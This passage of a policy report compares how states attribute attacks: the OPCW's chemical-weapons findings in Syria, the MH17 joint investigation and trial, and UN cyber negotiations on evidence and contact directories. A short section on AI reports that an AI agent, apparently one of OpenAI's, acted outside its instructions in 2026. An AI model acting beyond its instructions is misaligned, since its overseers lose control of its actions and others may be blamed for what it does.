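In response to the Ltamenah report's findings against the Syrian government, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never before imposed on any country.

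### What changed when the government fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. In February 2025 a member of the team entered the country for the first time, with a delegation led by the OPCW's director-general. The new president promised full access. In September Syrian officials gave the team documents about the Kafr Zeita attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

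Even with the new government's cooperation, the team did not visit Kafr Zeita before finishing its report. Security and logistical problems prevented a visit, and the team's experts thought the site would add little after so many years of damage.

It did help OPCW inspectors find weapons that the old government had hidden. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that they discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By June the authorities had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The discoveries proved that Assad's government had lied about its stockpile, which made its other denials less credible. The discoveries did not by themselves show who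 had carried out any particular attack.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. In November its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs and had since found equipment they believed was connected with chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). An office for special missions has taken over the team's work and is still trying to identify who was responsible for other attacks.

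### The objections from Russia and Syria

Russia argues that the member states had no right to create the team. In a statement after Assad's fall, its Permanent Mission to the UN called the team "illegitimate" and the decisions behind it a violation of the Convention. The legal dispute is over whether the 2018 vote applied the treaty or changed it. A single vote against a formal amendment would have defeated it, but the majority relied instead on the member states' existing power to oversee the treaty and review compliance. That reading is reasonable, since it is difficult to review compliance with a ban on chemical weapons without asking who used them. The team's limited role also supports it, because the team reports facts and leaves the legal judgment to governments.

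Russia also accuses the OPCW's staff of falsifying results and breaking the treaty's rules on how to investigate. Its most serious practical complaint is that investigators relied on evidence that others had collected. This is a weakness, but Syria was largely responsible because it kept the team out. Some evidence inside the country also disappeared. In 2021 Syria reported that an Israeli air strike had destroyed the two cylinders from Douma, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

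Douma also caused a dispute within the OPCW. In a document leaked in 2019, one of its inspectors judged that the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The OPCW replied that the inspector had not seen all the evidence. The identification team later examined the possibility that the attack had been staged and rejected it.

Assad's government called the Saraqib report "fabricated" and said that opponents staged attacks to incriminate it. In the Kafr Zeita case, it also argued that using chlorine in an open valley would have made no military sense. The team considered these claims but could not obtain any concrete information to support them, though it had asked the government for some in June 2024.

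The OPCW's findings gave willing governments a basis for action but did not persuade Russia, the accused government's main ally. At a Security Council meeting in June 2026, Russia's delegate said that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" (UN News, 2026). At the same meeting, China welcomed Syria's new cooperation but complained that some of the OPCW's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates (Xinhua, *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue*, 2026). In October, Russia and 17 other countries called for a review of the UN secretary-general's separate mechanism for investigating chemical and biological attacks.

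### How far the comparison with cyberattacks holds

The OPCW already had staff, approved laboratories and a treaty with 193 members when its supporters called the 2018 vote. They won a mandate just a month after requesting a session. Cyberspace has no treaty organisation with inspectors that a majority could give such a mandate. Willing governments could found one, but it would have no authority over countries that did not join.

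The Convention also bans all use of chemical weapons, so its members did not first have to agree on which attacks were unacceptable. No such ban covers hacking, and many governments that condemn cyberattacks also hack others.

Physical evidence often narrows the list of suspects more than computer code does. Once the team had concluded that a helicopter dropped the cylinder at Kafr Zeita, it could largely rule out the armed opposition, which had no helicopters. The team could also use the nature of an attack to infer who ordered it. After the Ltamenah report, its coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said that such strategic attacks could only have followed orders from senior commanders, according to The Times of Israel's *Watchdog*. A similar argument would be risky after a cyberattack, because a criminal gang or an AI agent may be able to do what once required a government.

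Chemists can divide a sample between laboratories and compare the results. Digital evidence is even easier to share in one respect, because investigators can copy a disk exactly and use a digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered the copy. But the fingerprint cannot show that the original records were genuine or complete, and investigators must also persuade victims, security companies or intelligence agencies to hand those records over. At Kafr Zeita, investigators could learn a great deal from a cylinder and from people who had been there, without having to get access to either from a foreign intelligence agency.

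The OPCW's more modest service of checking a country's technical findings would be easier to copy. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018, the United Kingdom asked the OPCW to check its identification of the poison. The OPCW took its own samples, sent them to several laboratories and confirmed the British result in less than six weeks, without naming a culprit. A cyber equivalent could check a victim's technical findings, such as a match between the malware and a known criminal group's tools, without having to decide whether a state was responsible. It would still need the victim's permission, and it would have to work far faster than the OPCW did in Salisbury to help a government with only hours to respond.

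## The MH17 joint investigation

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. The UN Security Council called for an independent international investigation but created no body to conduct one. Police and prosecutors from five countries investigated together instead. They traced the missile launcher to a Russian brigade and helped convict three men, but they never proved who had fired the missile or why.

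### Finding the cause without assigning blame

Ukraine had the right to run the accident inquiry because the plane fell on its territory, but it passed the task to the Dutch Safety Board, an independent agency. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, the only purpose of an accident inquiry is to prevent further accidents, so the Board could establish what had destroyed the plane but not who was to blame. That limit made it easier for opposing governments to take part. Russia sent representatives and commented on the draft report, although it disputed the conclusions.

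In its preliminary report of 9 September 2014, the Board said that many high-energy objects had struck the plane from outside and that there was no sign of a technical fault or crew error. The final report, on 13 October 2015, identified the weapon as a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile that both Russia and Ukraine possessed. Its warhead had exploded beside the cockpit. The Board calculated that the missile was launched from within an area of 320 square kilometres and left it to others to find out who had launched it. It also criticised Ukraine for keeping the airspace open to airliners, 160 of which had crossed the area that day.

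A similar inquiry into a power cut could establish whether a fault or an intruder caused it and leave the question of guilt to the police. The Board took eight weeks to reach the equivalent finding on MH17, whereas the criminal case took more than eight years to reach a verdict.

### What a joint investigation team is

Authorities in two or more countries can agree to form a joint investigation team to investigate a particular crime together for a limited period. A European Union convention of 2000 allows such teams, and a Council of Europe protocol extends them to other countries, including Ukraine. Without a team, a prosecutor who needs evidence from abroad usually has to send a formal request and may wait months for an answer. Team members can exchange evidence directly and ask colleagues to carry out a search or an interview in their own country. The Dutch court website's *Joint Investigation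 Team established* explains that the rules also allow courts in one member country to use evidence from another.

The team has no police powers of its own, and its members must follow the law of the country where they are working. It cannot compel a country outside the agreement to help. It also cannot convict anyone, so a national prosecutor has to take the evidence to court.

On 28 July 2014, Ukraine and 11 countries that had lost citizens met at Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and agreed to form the MH17 joint investigation team, Rappler reported. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium and Ukraine signed the agreement on 7 August, three weeks after the crash. Malaysia took part from the beginning and became a member shortly afterwards. According to Interfax's *Investigators from four states sign Boeing crash inquiry agreement*, the investigating agencies signed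 directly, without their foreign ministries, which Ukraine's prosecutors called unprecedented.

Ukraine's prosecutors also said the four countries had agreed to disclose their findings only at the end. In practice, the team published them in stages from 2016, partly to appeal for witnesses.

### From the missile to the suspects

Governments had a broad idea of what had happened almost at once. On 18 July 2014 President Barack Obama said the missile had come from separatist-held territory, but proving each further step took much longer.

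| Finding | Published by | Date | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from outside struck the plane | Dutch Safety Board | 9 September 2014 | 8 weeks |
| The weapon was a Buk missile | Dutch Safety Board | 13 October 2015 | 1 year 3 months |
| The launch site was a field near Pervomaiskyi, and the launcher came from Russia | Investigation team | 28 September 2016 | 2 years 2 months |
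| The launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade | Investigation team | 24 May 2018 | 3 years 10 months |
| Four men were suspects | Investigation team | 19 June 2019 | 4 years 11 months |
| Three of the four were guilty | District Court of The Hague | 17 November 2022 | 8 years 4 months |
| Russia had broken international aviation law | ICAO Council | 12 May 2025 | 10 years 10 months |
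| Russia had violated human rights law | European Court of Human Rights | 9 July 2025 | Almost 11 years |

The team collected its own evidence of the weapon from the wreckage and the victims' bodies. Investigators found bow-tie-shaped metal fragments, a distinctive part of one type of Buk warhead. One fragment, from the body of a crew member, had traces of cockpit glass on it, which showed it had passed through the window.

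The team combined intercepted phone calls with photographs, videos and witness statements to find the launch site. In the calls, separatists asked for better air defences and later arranged to move a Buk. Photographs and videos showed the launcher on a truck heading to the area, and a video from the next morning showed it heading towards Russia with a missile missing. The European Space Agency helped the team interpret satellite images, and radar data showed no other aircraft close enough to have shot the airliner down.

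The United States had secret evidence of the missile launch but did not want to publish it. It gave the joint investigation team a written conclusion and let a Dutch counterterrorism prosecutor and Dutch military intelligence inspect the underlying material. The prosecutor could therefore check the conclusion against the evidence, although outsiders still had to trust the prosecutor's account. Governments could use the same arrangement after a cyberattack to let someone check a finding without making sources and methods public.

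The team traced the launcher to the 53rd Brigade by its paint, markings and damage. After comparing many vehicles, it found that combination on only one. Images from June 2014 showed that vehicle in a convoy of the brigade driving from its base in Kursk towards the Ukrainian border. Investigators also interviewed members of the brigade, according to the Dutch police.

Bellingcat, a group of online investigators that had started work only days before the crash, had linked the launcher to the same brigade on 8 November 2014, less than four months after the crash. The official team took almost four years to publish that finding. Bellingcat used publicly available photos and videos, many of them posted by Russians who had seen the convoy pass.

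The comparison is slightly unfair to the team because it had to prepare evidence for a trial. It needed to establish where images came from, rule out other launchers and protect witnesses. It may also have known more than it published. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the delay came from proving an answer that was already available.

### Russia's changing explanations

On 21 July 2014, four days after the crash, Russia's defence ministry presented radar data that it said showed a Ukrainian fighter jet climbing towards the airliner. It also said that Ukrainian Buk units were in the region. In June 2015 Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, announced that a Buk missile had destroyed the plane. It placed the launch near Zaroshchenske, a village it said Ukrainian forces controlled.

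In September 2016, two days before the team named a different launch site, the ministry released new radar data and said that no missile had come from the direction of that site. In September 2018, it released documents that it said traced the missile's serial numbers to a Ukrainian unit, and it called the videos of the launcher fake.

Some of these accounts contradict each other, since a missile fired from the ground and a fighter jet could not both have brought down the plane. The investigators still had to examine them, because a defence lawyer could raise any of them at trial. The Hague court rejected the alternative explanations in 2022. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had disclosed "inaccurate and fabricated information" and obstructed attempts to establish the cause.

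Russia also prevented an international trial. On 29 July 2015 Malaysia, with the other team countries, asked the Security Council to create a tribunal. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that a tribunal was premature. Unlike OPCW members, who would use a majority vote in 2018, the team countries had no ready way round the veto, and in July 2017 they chose the Dutch courts instead. A treaty between the Netherlands and Ukraine let Dutch prosecutors bring charges for all 298 deaths, including those of non-Dutch victims.

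### Ukraine as investigator and interested party

Ukraine was a member of the team, but it was also at war with the suspects and owned missiles of the same type. Its security service supplied many of the intercepted calls. Russia's foreign ministry cites this conflict of interest when it calls the evidence fabricated. The ministry also calls the Netherlands an interested party, according to Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling* (2025).

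The objection deserves an answer even though it comes from the accused state. A security service at war has a motive to select or alter recordings, and joining the team did not oblige Ukraine to hand over everything that might embarrass it.

Dutch prosecutors led the investigation, and the team checked Ukraine's material against other evidence. Investigators compared intercepted calls with phone company records showing which masts the phones had used, and with dated images of the launcher along its route. A forger would have had to make hundreds of calls agree with photographs taken by strangers. To match the launcher to the Russian brigade, investigators also used images from inside Russia, which Ukraine's security service did not control.

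The trial added an outside check because the judges were independent of the team and lawyers for one defendant, Oleg Pulatov, challenged the evidence. The court considered whether Ukraine had manipulated the calls and found no indication that it had.

These safeguards did not satisfy everyone in Malaysia, even though it belonged to the team and the airline was Malaysian. In May 2018 the transport minister, Anthony Loke, said there was no conclusive evidence against Russia. After the team named the suspects in June 2019, Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad dismissed the case as hearsay and said that accusing Russia had been a political aim from the beginning.

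Malaysia's investigators nevertheless stayed in the team. Joint work on evidence did not commit the governments to a joint accusation. The day after the team identified the brigade, the Netherlands and Australia formally held Russia responsible under international law, but Malaysia did not join them. Its position has since moved closer to theirs. In the Dutch government's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (September 2026), Malaysia joined the other four countries in describing the 2025 rulings against Russia as major steps towards truth and justice.

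### The trial and the end of the investigation

The trial opened on 9 March 2020 with none of the four defendants present, and only Pulatov sent lawyers. On 17 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinsky, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, of murder and of causing the plane to crash. Girkin had been the separatists' senior military commander, Dubinsky had led their military intelligence and Kharchenko had commanded a unit under Dubinsky.

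The court sentenced them to life imprisonment for their parts in obtaining or deploying the launcher, but did not find that any of them had fired the missile. It acquitted Pulatov because the evidence did not show that he had contributed to the launcher's use. The prosecutors did not appeal.

The crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military plane. The court held that this did not excuse the defendants, because they had no right to shoot down military planes either. International law protects soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but the court decided that the separatists did not qualify for this protection.

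The court also found that Russia had overall control of the separatists' self-declared republic, as Arab News' *International team suspends investigation into MH17 downing* explains. It needed this finding to decide what kind of armed conflict was under way. But this was a criminal trial of individuals, so the judgment did not settle Russia's own liability to the victims' countries.

The team continued to look for the launcher's crew and the people who had sent it. On 8 February 2023 it reported "strong indications" that President Vladimir Putin had decided to supply the launcher. In one intercepted call, a speaker said that a decision on arms had to wait because the only person who could make it was at a summit in France. The prosecutors did not consider the evidence conclusive enough for a conviction. Putin also has immunity from prosecution in foreign courts while he is president, according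 to the University of Newcastle's *Why is the MH17 investigation shutting down*.

The team then suspended its work. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Strong indications that Russian president decided on supplying Buk* (2023), prosecutors could not prove who the crew members were. They therefore could not learn what orders the crew had received, what it knew when it fired or why it chose that target. Andy Kraag of the Dutch police told relatives and reporters that the answer "still remains in Russia", according to PBS. The investigators kept phone lines open for witnesses and could resume the case.

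### The rulings against Russia

The Netherlands and Australia pursued Russia itself through separate cases. In March 2022 they brought a complaint to the ICAO Council, where no country has a veto. They argued that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention, the main civil aviation treaty, which prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia took part in the proceedings at first but withdrew in June 2024.

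On 12 May 2025 the ICAO council upheld the complaint in a secret ballot. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vliegramp MH17* (2025), a letter to parliament, gives the result as 22 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The council had never before decided the substance of a dispute between states. However, its members are governments, and the secret ballot does not show how each of them weighed the evidence.

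On 9 July 2025, in a case the Netherlands had brought five years earlier, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the deaths and for failing to investigate them properly. It also found that Russia's denials had added so severely to the relatives' suffering that they amounted to inhuman treatment. The court did not have to identify the missile crew, because it held Russia responsible for the actions of the separatists as well as those of its own soldiers. A court can therefore attribute an act to a state without knowing who carried it out.

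These rulings are not fully independent confirmations of the team's work. ULAG, a group of Ukrainian lawyers, notes that the human rights court relied on evidence from the Dutch criminal case. The judges assessed that evidence themselves but did not repeat the investigation, so a serious error in the original material could have affected every later decision.

Neither ruling has yet led to compensation. The human rights court postponed its decision on damages, and the Kremlin considers the court's judgment void. The ICAO Council ordered Australia, the Netherlands and Russia to negotiate over reparations. Australia and the Netherlands sent Russia two diplomatic notes in August 2025, but Russia never replied, according to the European Union's July 2026 statement *Ukraine*.

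On 18 September 2025 Russia instead appealed to the International Court of Justice. It argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict and that the council therefore had no power to decide the case. As a fallback, Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack to Russia, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

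The Convention does preserve states' "freedom of action" in war. In *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) argues that a state should not gain this freedom by starting a war illegally. But he concedes that the argument would be difficult to use here, because Russia's legal status as the aggressor in eastern Ukraine was less clear in 2014 than after its full-scale invasion in 2022. The council took a simpler view, accepting that military operations which comply with the laws of war do not breach the ban, but still finding that Russia had breached it.

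The appeal suspends the council's decision. In November 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that the case had moved on to its substance and that Russia had submitted its own evidence, according to the state news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). By then the disaster had cost the Dutch government more than €220 million, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026).

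### What the team could do without Russia

The team succeeded as far as it did because so much evidence was outside Russia's control. The wreckage had fallen in Ukraine, the separatists had used Ukrainian phone networks, and bystanders had filmed the launcher. Five countries could use this material to build a case that held up in court and that Russia could not veto.

Most of the missing evidence, including the crew's names and orders, was in Russia. The team could ask for it but had no way to get it. The Dutch authorities also could not arrest the convicted men there. After a cyberattack, a similar gap in the evidence could leave investigators unable to tell whether a military unit had acted on orders or by mistake.

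Joint investigation teams have also pursued incidents with no state behind them. In March 2019 ransomware disrupted the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. Norway, France, the United Kingdom and Ukraine formed a team that September, and in October 2021 police took action against 12 suspects in Ukraine and Switzerland. The team helped police reach the suspects, but Norsk Hydro had already identified the attack as ransomware and announced this on the first day.

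## Attribution in the United Nations cyber negotiations

No treaty sets out how governments should attribute a cyberattack, whereas the OPCW's investigators work under a treaty and the MH17 team relied on criminal law. Governments have been negotiating about computer security at the UN since 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on the subject. They have agreed on voluntary guidance for a state that is considering an accusation, and on a directory of officials to contact after an incident. They still disagree about whether an accuser must show its evidence, and they have not created a UN body that could check it.

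### The agreed wording

Until 2018 the main negotiations took place in Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), committees of experts from up to 25 countries that could adopt a report only if every member agreed. In 2013 one of these groups affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace, as interface's *The UN’s New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* recounts. (The think tank interface was formerly called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung.)

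The 2015 group had experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Its report contains three statements on attribution:

- Signs that an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state.
- Accusations that a state has organised wrongful acts "should be substantiated".
- After an incident, states should consider "all relevant information", including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. This is norm 13(b), one of 11 voluntary norms in the report.

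The first statement reflects the difference between tracing a machine and identifying who used it. The second is much vaguer, because the experts did not specify how strong the evidence must be, who should see it, or whether the accuser must show it before going public. They also put the second statement in their chapter on international law, outside the list of norms, and wrote only that the group "noted" it.

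The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017, mainly because its members disagreed about self-defence, countermeasures and the law of war. In December 2018 the General Assembly voted 119 to 46 to adopt resolution 73/27, sponsored by Russia, which created an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that any UN member could join. The United States sponsored a separate resolution that created another GGE, and the two forums met in parallel from 2019 to 2021.

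Resolution 73/27 also contained a revised list of norms. The resolution moved the sentence about substantiating accusations into that list, beside the wording of norm 13(b). The United States and most European countries voted against the resolution and still treat the 2015 list as the agreed one, while Russia cites the resolution's 2018 list.

In 2021 the last GGE explained how a state should apply norm 13(b). A victim state should consider the incident's technical features, scope, scale and impact, the wider context, and the results of consultations between the states concerned. It should support each part of its assessment with facts. In the power company's case, investigators would examine the intruder's tools and find out how many substations it had reached. Officials would consider whether relations with the rival had recently worsened, and they would talk to the rival before accusing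 it.

Consultation could shorten recognition time the most, because the rival's police might already know the intruder as a criminal gang. But a guilty government could lie or use the warning to destroy evidence. The experts left it to the victim to decide how much to trust the answer.

The 2021 group also recommended future UN work on how states could compare their attribution practices. This is a modest form of cooperation, since governments can explain their methods to one another without sharing evidence about a particular attack.

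A second OEWG met from 2021 to 2025 and ended by creating a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first session in March 2026. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* lists attribution among the legal questions that states agree need more work. ("ICT", short for information and communications technologies, is the UN's usual term for cyber.) Ten years after the 2015 report, governments had therefore reaffirmed its wording without settling what it required of them.

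### Whether an accuser must show its evidence

Western governments regard attribution as a sovereign decision. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds to an attack, although there may be political pressure to do so. The British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same view in 2018, as did the German government in a 2021 position paper. Their main practical concern is protecting sources and methods. The law on state responsibility supports their position on disclosure, because the International Law Commission's articles contain no duty to publish evidence.

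Russia wants a stricter rule on evidence. On 22 July 2026, at the Global Mechanism's first substantive plenary, its delegate called on negotiators to add the norms in resolution 73/27 to a proposed checklist for implementing the voluntary norms. The delegate said one of the resolution's norms requires a state to provide evidence when it attributes a cyberattack, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). China's foreign ministry also regularly responds to accusations by demanding sufficient evidence.

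Russia's description goes further than the resolution, which only repeats that accusations "should be substantiated". A government could substantiate an accusation by showing its evidence to allies or to a court, without giving it to the accused. But the Western reading gives that wording very little effect, since a government could claim to have complied without showing its evidence to anyone.

There is a good argument for more disclosure, because an accused state cannot answer evidence it has not seen and countries without their own intelligence services have to decide whom to believe. Russia is a poor advocate for this argument, because in the MH17 case it rejected evidence that investigators had published and a court had tested. A duty to publish would also favour attackers careful enough to leave traces that only a secret source can detect.

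Many governments belong to neither camp. The table shows what eight delegations said about attribution at the July plenary and whether they wanted a new treaty on state behaviour in cyberspace.

| Country | On attribution | New treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Accusers should provide evidence | Yes |
| Cuba | No multilateral mechanism impartially establishes where incidents come from | Yes |
| Iran | The difficulty of attribution is one reason for additional legal rules | Yes |
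| Indonesia | It should be objective, transparent and based on technical standards, never a political instrument | Not stated |
| Costa Rica | States should distinguish technical, political and legal attribution | Not stated |
| Malawi | Attribution to a state is a legal decision that needs credible evidence | Only if real gaps appear and there is broad consensus |
| South Korea | Anonymity, speed and technical complexity make it harder | No |
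| Ukraine | States should cooperate more on it and hold violators accountable | No |

Indonesia's position offers some ground for compromise. Governments could agree on common technical methods, and on what an accusation should explain, without promising to publish intelligence. Costa Rica's distinction would also help, because a government could announce that it had identified the tools used in an attack but not yet a responsible state. Such a partial announcement might be the most useful kind when no state is behind the incident.

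On 23 July, Côte d'Ivoire's delegate warned that uncertainty about the origin or purpose of an incident can quickly create tension, and urged states to establish the facts and avoid premature accusations, according to the United Nations transcript. Other governments used the plenary to repeat earlier accusations. Romania's delegate recalled that Romania had joined EU members and allies on 13 July in condemning cyber activity by groups that they said Russia controlled, according to the transcript.

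### A treaty, a mechanism and the consensus rule

Cuba raised the lack of an impartial attribution mechanism at the plenary's fifth meeting, on 22 July 2026. Its delegate argued that without one, claims about where an incident came from are easy to manipulate. The delegate did not explain who would run such a mechanism, where it would get evidence or whether states would have to accept its findings, and instead called for a binding treaty negotiated at the UN.

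Russia has presented an outline of such a treaty, which it calls a convention on international information security. China told the July plenary that the Russian proposal was a very good basis for discussion, and Iran described it as a possible contribution. Russia and Iran both pointed to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025 and had 78 signatories by the time of the plenary. Iran argued that governments would not have needed to negotiate that convention if existing law had been sufficient.

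The comparison only partly supports them. Police forces have a common interest in catching thieves, whereas a treaty on state behaviour would restrict the governments negotiating it. Governments did agree, in the cybercrime convention, on ways to exchange evidence about criminals. When no state is behind an incident, such exchanges matter more than a rule about accusing other states.

Digital Watch finds that most countries see no need for a new treaty on state behaviour. France complained at the plenary that the treaty's keenest supporters were violating existing law. Kiribati's three-member delegation said the cybercrime negotiations had taken three years and nearly all the effort it could spare, yet had not made the country's networks any safer. Kiribati wants help understanding the existing rules before it decides whether new ones are needed.

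Any decision by the Global Mechanism requires consensus. *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a report by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, warns that treating consensus as unanimity could slow the work and weaken the results. Russia, supported by Iran, wants the consensus rule to also cover the agendas, recommendations and outside participants of the mechanism's smaller working groups.

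The rule has already delayed much simpler matters than attribution. At the March session, delegates could not agree on the wording of one agenda item, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. They did not adopt the agenda until the July plenary opened. The voluntary checklist that Russia wanted to expand did not win approval in 2025.

An attribution body would have much less chance of being approved. Governments that expect to be accused could block it, and so could those that want to keep attribution decisions for themselves. OPCW members avoided this problem in 2018 because their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.

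A majority could still act through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly did this in 2016, when it created the UN body that prepares files for prosecutors on crimes in Syria. Supporters of a cyber mechanism could try the same route, but the mechanism would lose much of its value if the accused states rejected it from the start. The Assembly also could not compel governments or companies to hand over their records.

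Outside experts could contribute some of the missing knowledge, as the designers of non-governmental attribution bodies had hoped, but individual states can keep them out of the plenary. According to the United Nations transcript, eight states objected to applicants in 2026, and the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, could not persuade any of them to change their minds. The United Kingdom said the excluded groups included legal scholars from the University of Exeter. Supporters of the objections reply that the agreed rules allow such objections and that excluding applicants keeps the discussions from becoming politicised, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Even so, a discussion of attribution is unlikely to get far beyond general principles without the companies and researchers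 who do much of the investigating.

### A directory for urgent questions

The points-of-contact directory is the UN's most practical contribution to attribution. It opened in May 2024 as one of eight voluntary confidence-building measures, agreed practices meant to reduce misunderstanding between states. Each participating government can name a diplomatic contact and a technical contact, the latter usually from its national response team. The UN's disarmament office maintains the directory. Russia told the plenary that 125 of the UN's 193 members had joined by July 2026.

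If the power company's government used the directory, its technical contact could send network addresses to the rival's technical contact and ask who had used them. Its diplomatic contact could explain that the request was not an accusation. The rival might reply that the addresses belonged to a local company's server, which criminals had broken into. The first government would still need to check the answer, but it would have a specific lead that did not depend on its own intelligence.

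The rival does not have to reply, and states have not agreed on what a request should contain. The UN secretariat published a proposed template in April 2025, but the working group did not adopt it. Thailand wants the template to show how urgent and confidential a request is. Russia thinks the template could work for diplomats but says technical staff need more precise data, and it has prepared its own drafts. Côte d'Ivoire wants the template to stay simple enough for emergencies. A short first message followed by a more detailed technical request would satisfy most of these concerns.

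The disarmament office holds regular exercises and "ping tests", which check whether the listed contacts respond. Russia said on 23 July that some contacts were "dead" and asked the UN to tell states the test results. It also complained that some governments had listed people with no authority to cooperate, or technical contacts who were not always available. These problems would matter most in a crisis, when a government may reach an official who cannot help.

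Russia also complained that some governments, particularly those that accuse other states of attacks, ignored its requests for political reasons. The complaint is plausible, but it comes from one side and includes no examples. Australia's delegate warned against overwhelming contacts with requests or creating unreasonable expectations of a response. Digital Watch reports very mixed feedback from states on the directory as a whole.

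The two sides also disagree about the directory's purpose. Russia presents it as its own initiative and as an alternative to what it calls unsubstantiated political attributions. Australia and the Netherlands see it as an addition to other channels, and neither accepts that a government must use it before making a public accusation. If the directory became a compulsory first step, a guilty state could delay an accusation by asking for more information.

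Vanuatu's delegate pointed out that in small countries the same few officials may have to answer requests through the UN directory, the cybercrime convention's round-the-clock network, regional contacts and other countries' response teams, and asked for clear guidance on which channel to use for which purpose. The Netherlands argues that the directory is most useful when two countries have no working line of communication. Governments with a bilateral hotline, or with close ties between their response teams, would probably use those first.

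Tonga's experience supports this. After an attack on its health system in 2025, Tonga got help quickly through partners it already knew, and later made a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. Its delegate credited relationships built before the crisis, but also strongly supported the directory.

Governments could use the directory to send a small amount of evidence, such as indicators of compromise or the time of an intrusion. It is much less suitable for complete disk images, secret intelligence or material for a trial. Cameroon has proposed gradually adding features for secure communication and voluntary exchanges of information. Even with those features, the directory would only deliver the evidence, and each government would still have to judge it alone.

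Practice might help more than new features. According to NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association, Russia plans to train contacts to work together as part of a wider programme for developing countries that includes cyber exercises under UN auspices. Rivals would probably find it easier to join an exercise about a criminal attack than one in which the culprit is a state.

### AI and the December meetings

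Delegates at the July plenary discussed AI mainly as making cyberattacks faster and easier. UNIDIR reports that France, Japan and Brazil were among those that described it as automating the search for software weaknesses, spreading convincing phishing messages and allowing attackers with fewer resources to do more. Pakistan warned about cyber warfare accelerated by AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross was concerned that AI could lead to indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation.

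These warnings mean that an attack's sophistication is no longer good evidence of state involvement. Delegates also said that states, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers are increasingly hard to tell apart, partly because governments use private groups to hide their own role.

However, the existing norms assume a human culprit and offer little guidance on an AI agent that acts outside its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in the month of the plenary. A government could apply norm 13(b) to such a case by treating the possibility of an errant agent as part of "all relevant information". It would then need to ask the agent's developer or compute provider for records, but the UN directory lists only government contacts.

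The Global Mechanism's two working groups, called dedicated thematic groups, could take up this problem. Australia and Egypt will lead the first, on emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the second, on the basic capacities that countries need to protect such infrastructure. The groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

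Switzerland, speaking for 33 countries, asked the chair in July to arrange discussions of how the law would apply in realistic scenarios, including attacks on hospitals, water systems and energy networks. A scenario in which participants do not know at first whether a state is involved would test the 2021 guidance much better than another round of prepared speeches. But the two groups share one week of meetings each year and can only make recommendations, which the next plenary, in 2027, would have to adopt by consensus.

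## Coordinated attributions by allied governments

A group of mostly Western governments now makes accusations together, while UN negotiators argue about what an accuser must show. The practice took shape in December 2017, when the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia blamed North Korea for WannaCry, ransomware that had spread around the world that May. *Re-ordering accountability* (2026) counts 20 joint attributions between 2015 and 2025. The early ones mostly concerned disruptive attacks linked to Russia, while Chinese espionage became more prominent from 2023.

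When a dozen governments name the same culprit, the strength of the evidence depends on how many of them investigated for themselves, which is often unclear from their statements.

### How governments make a joint attribution

Suppose investigators conclude that the intruder at the power company works for a rival state, and the victim's government wants its allies to say so too. Much of the process is secret, but the national procedures that Stiftung Neue Verantwortung describes suggest roughly these steps:

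1. The government builds its case. In the United States, a White House official chairs the Cyber Response Group, in which diplomats, prosecutors, soldiers and intelligence officers consider how to respond and what to say publicly.
2. It writes a version that it can release to allies, leaving out details that would expose its sources and methods.
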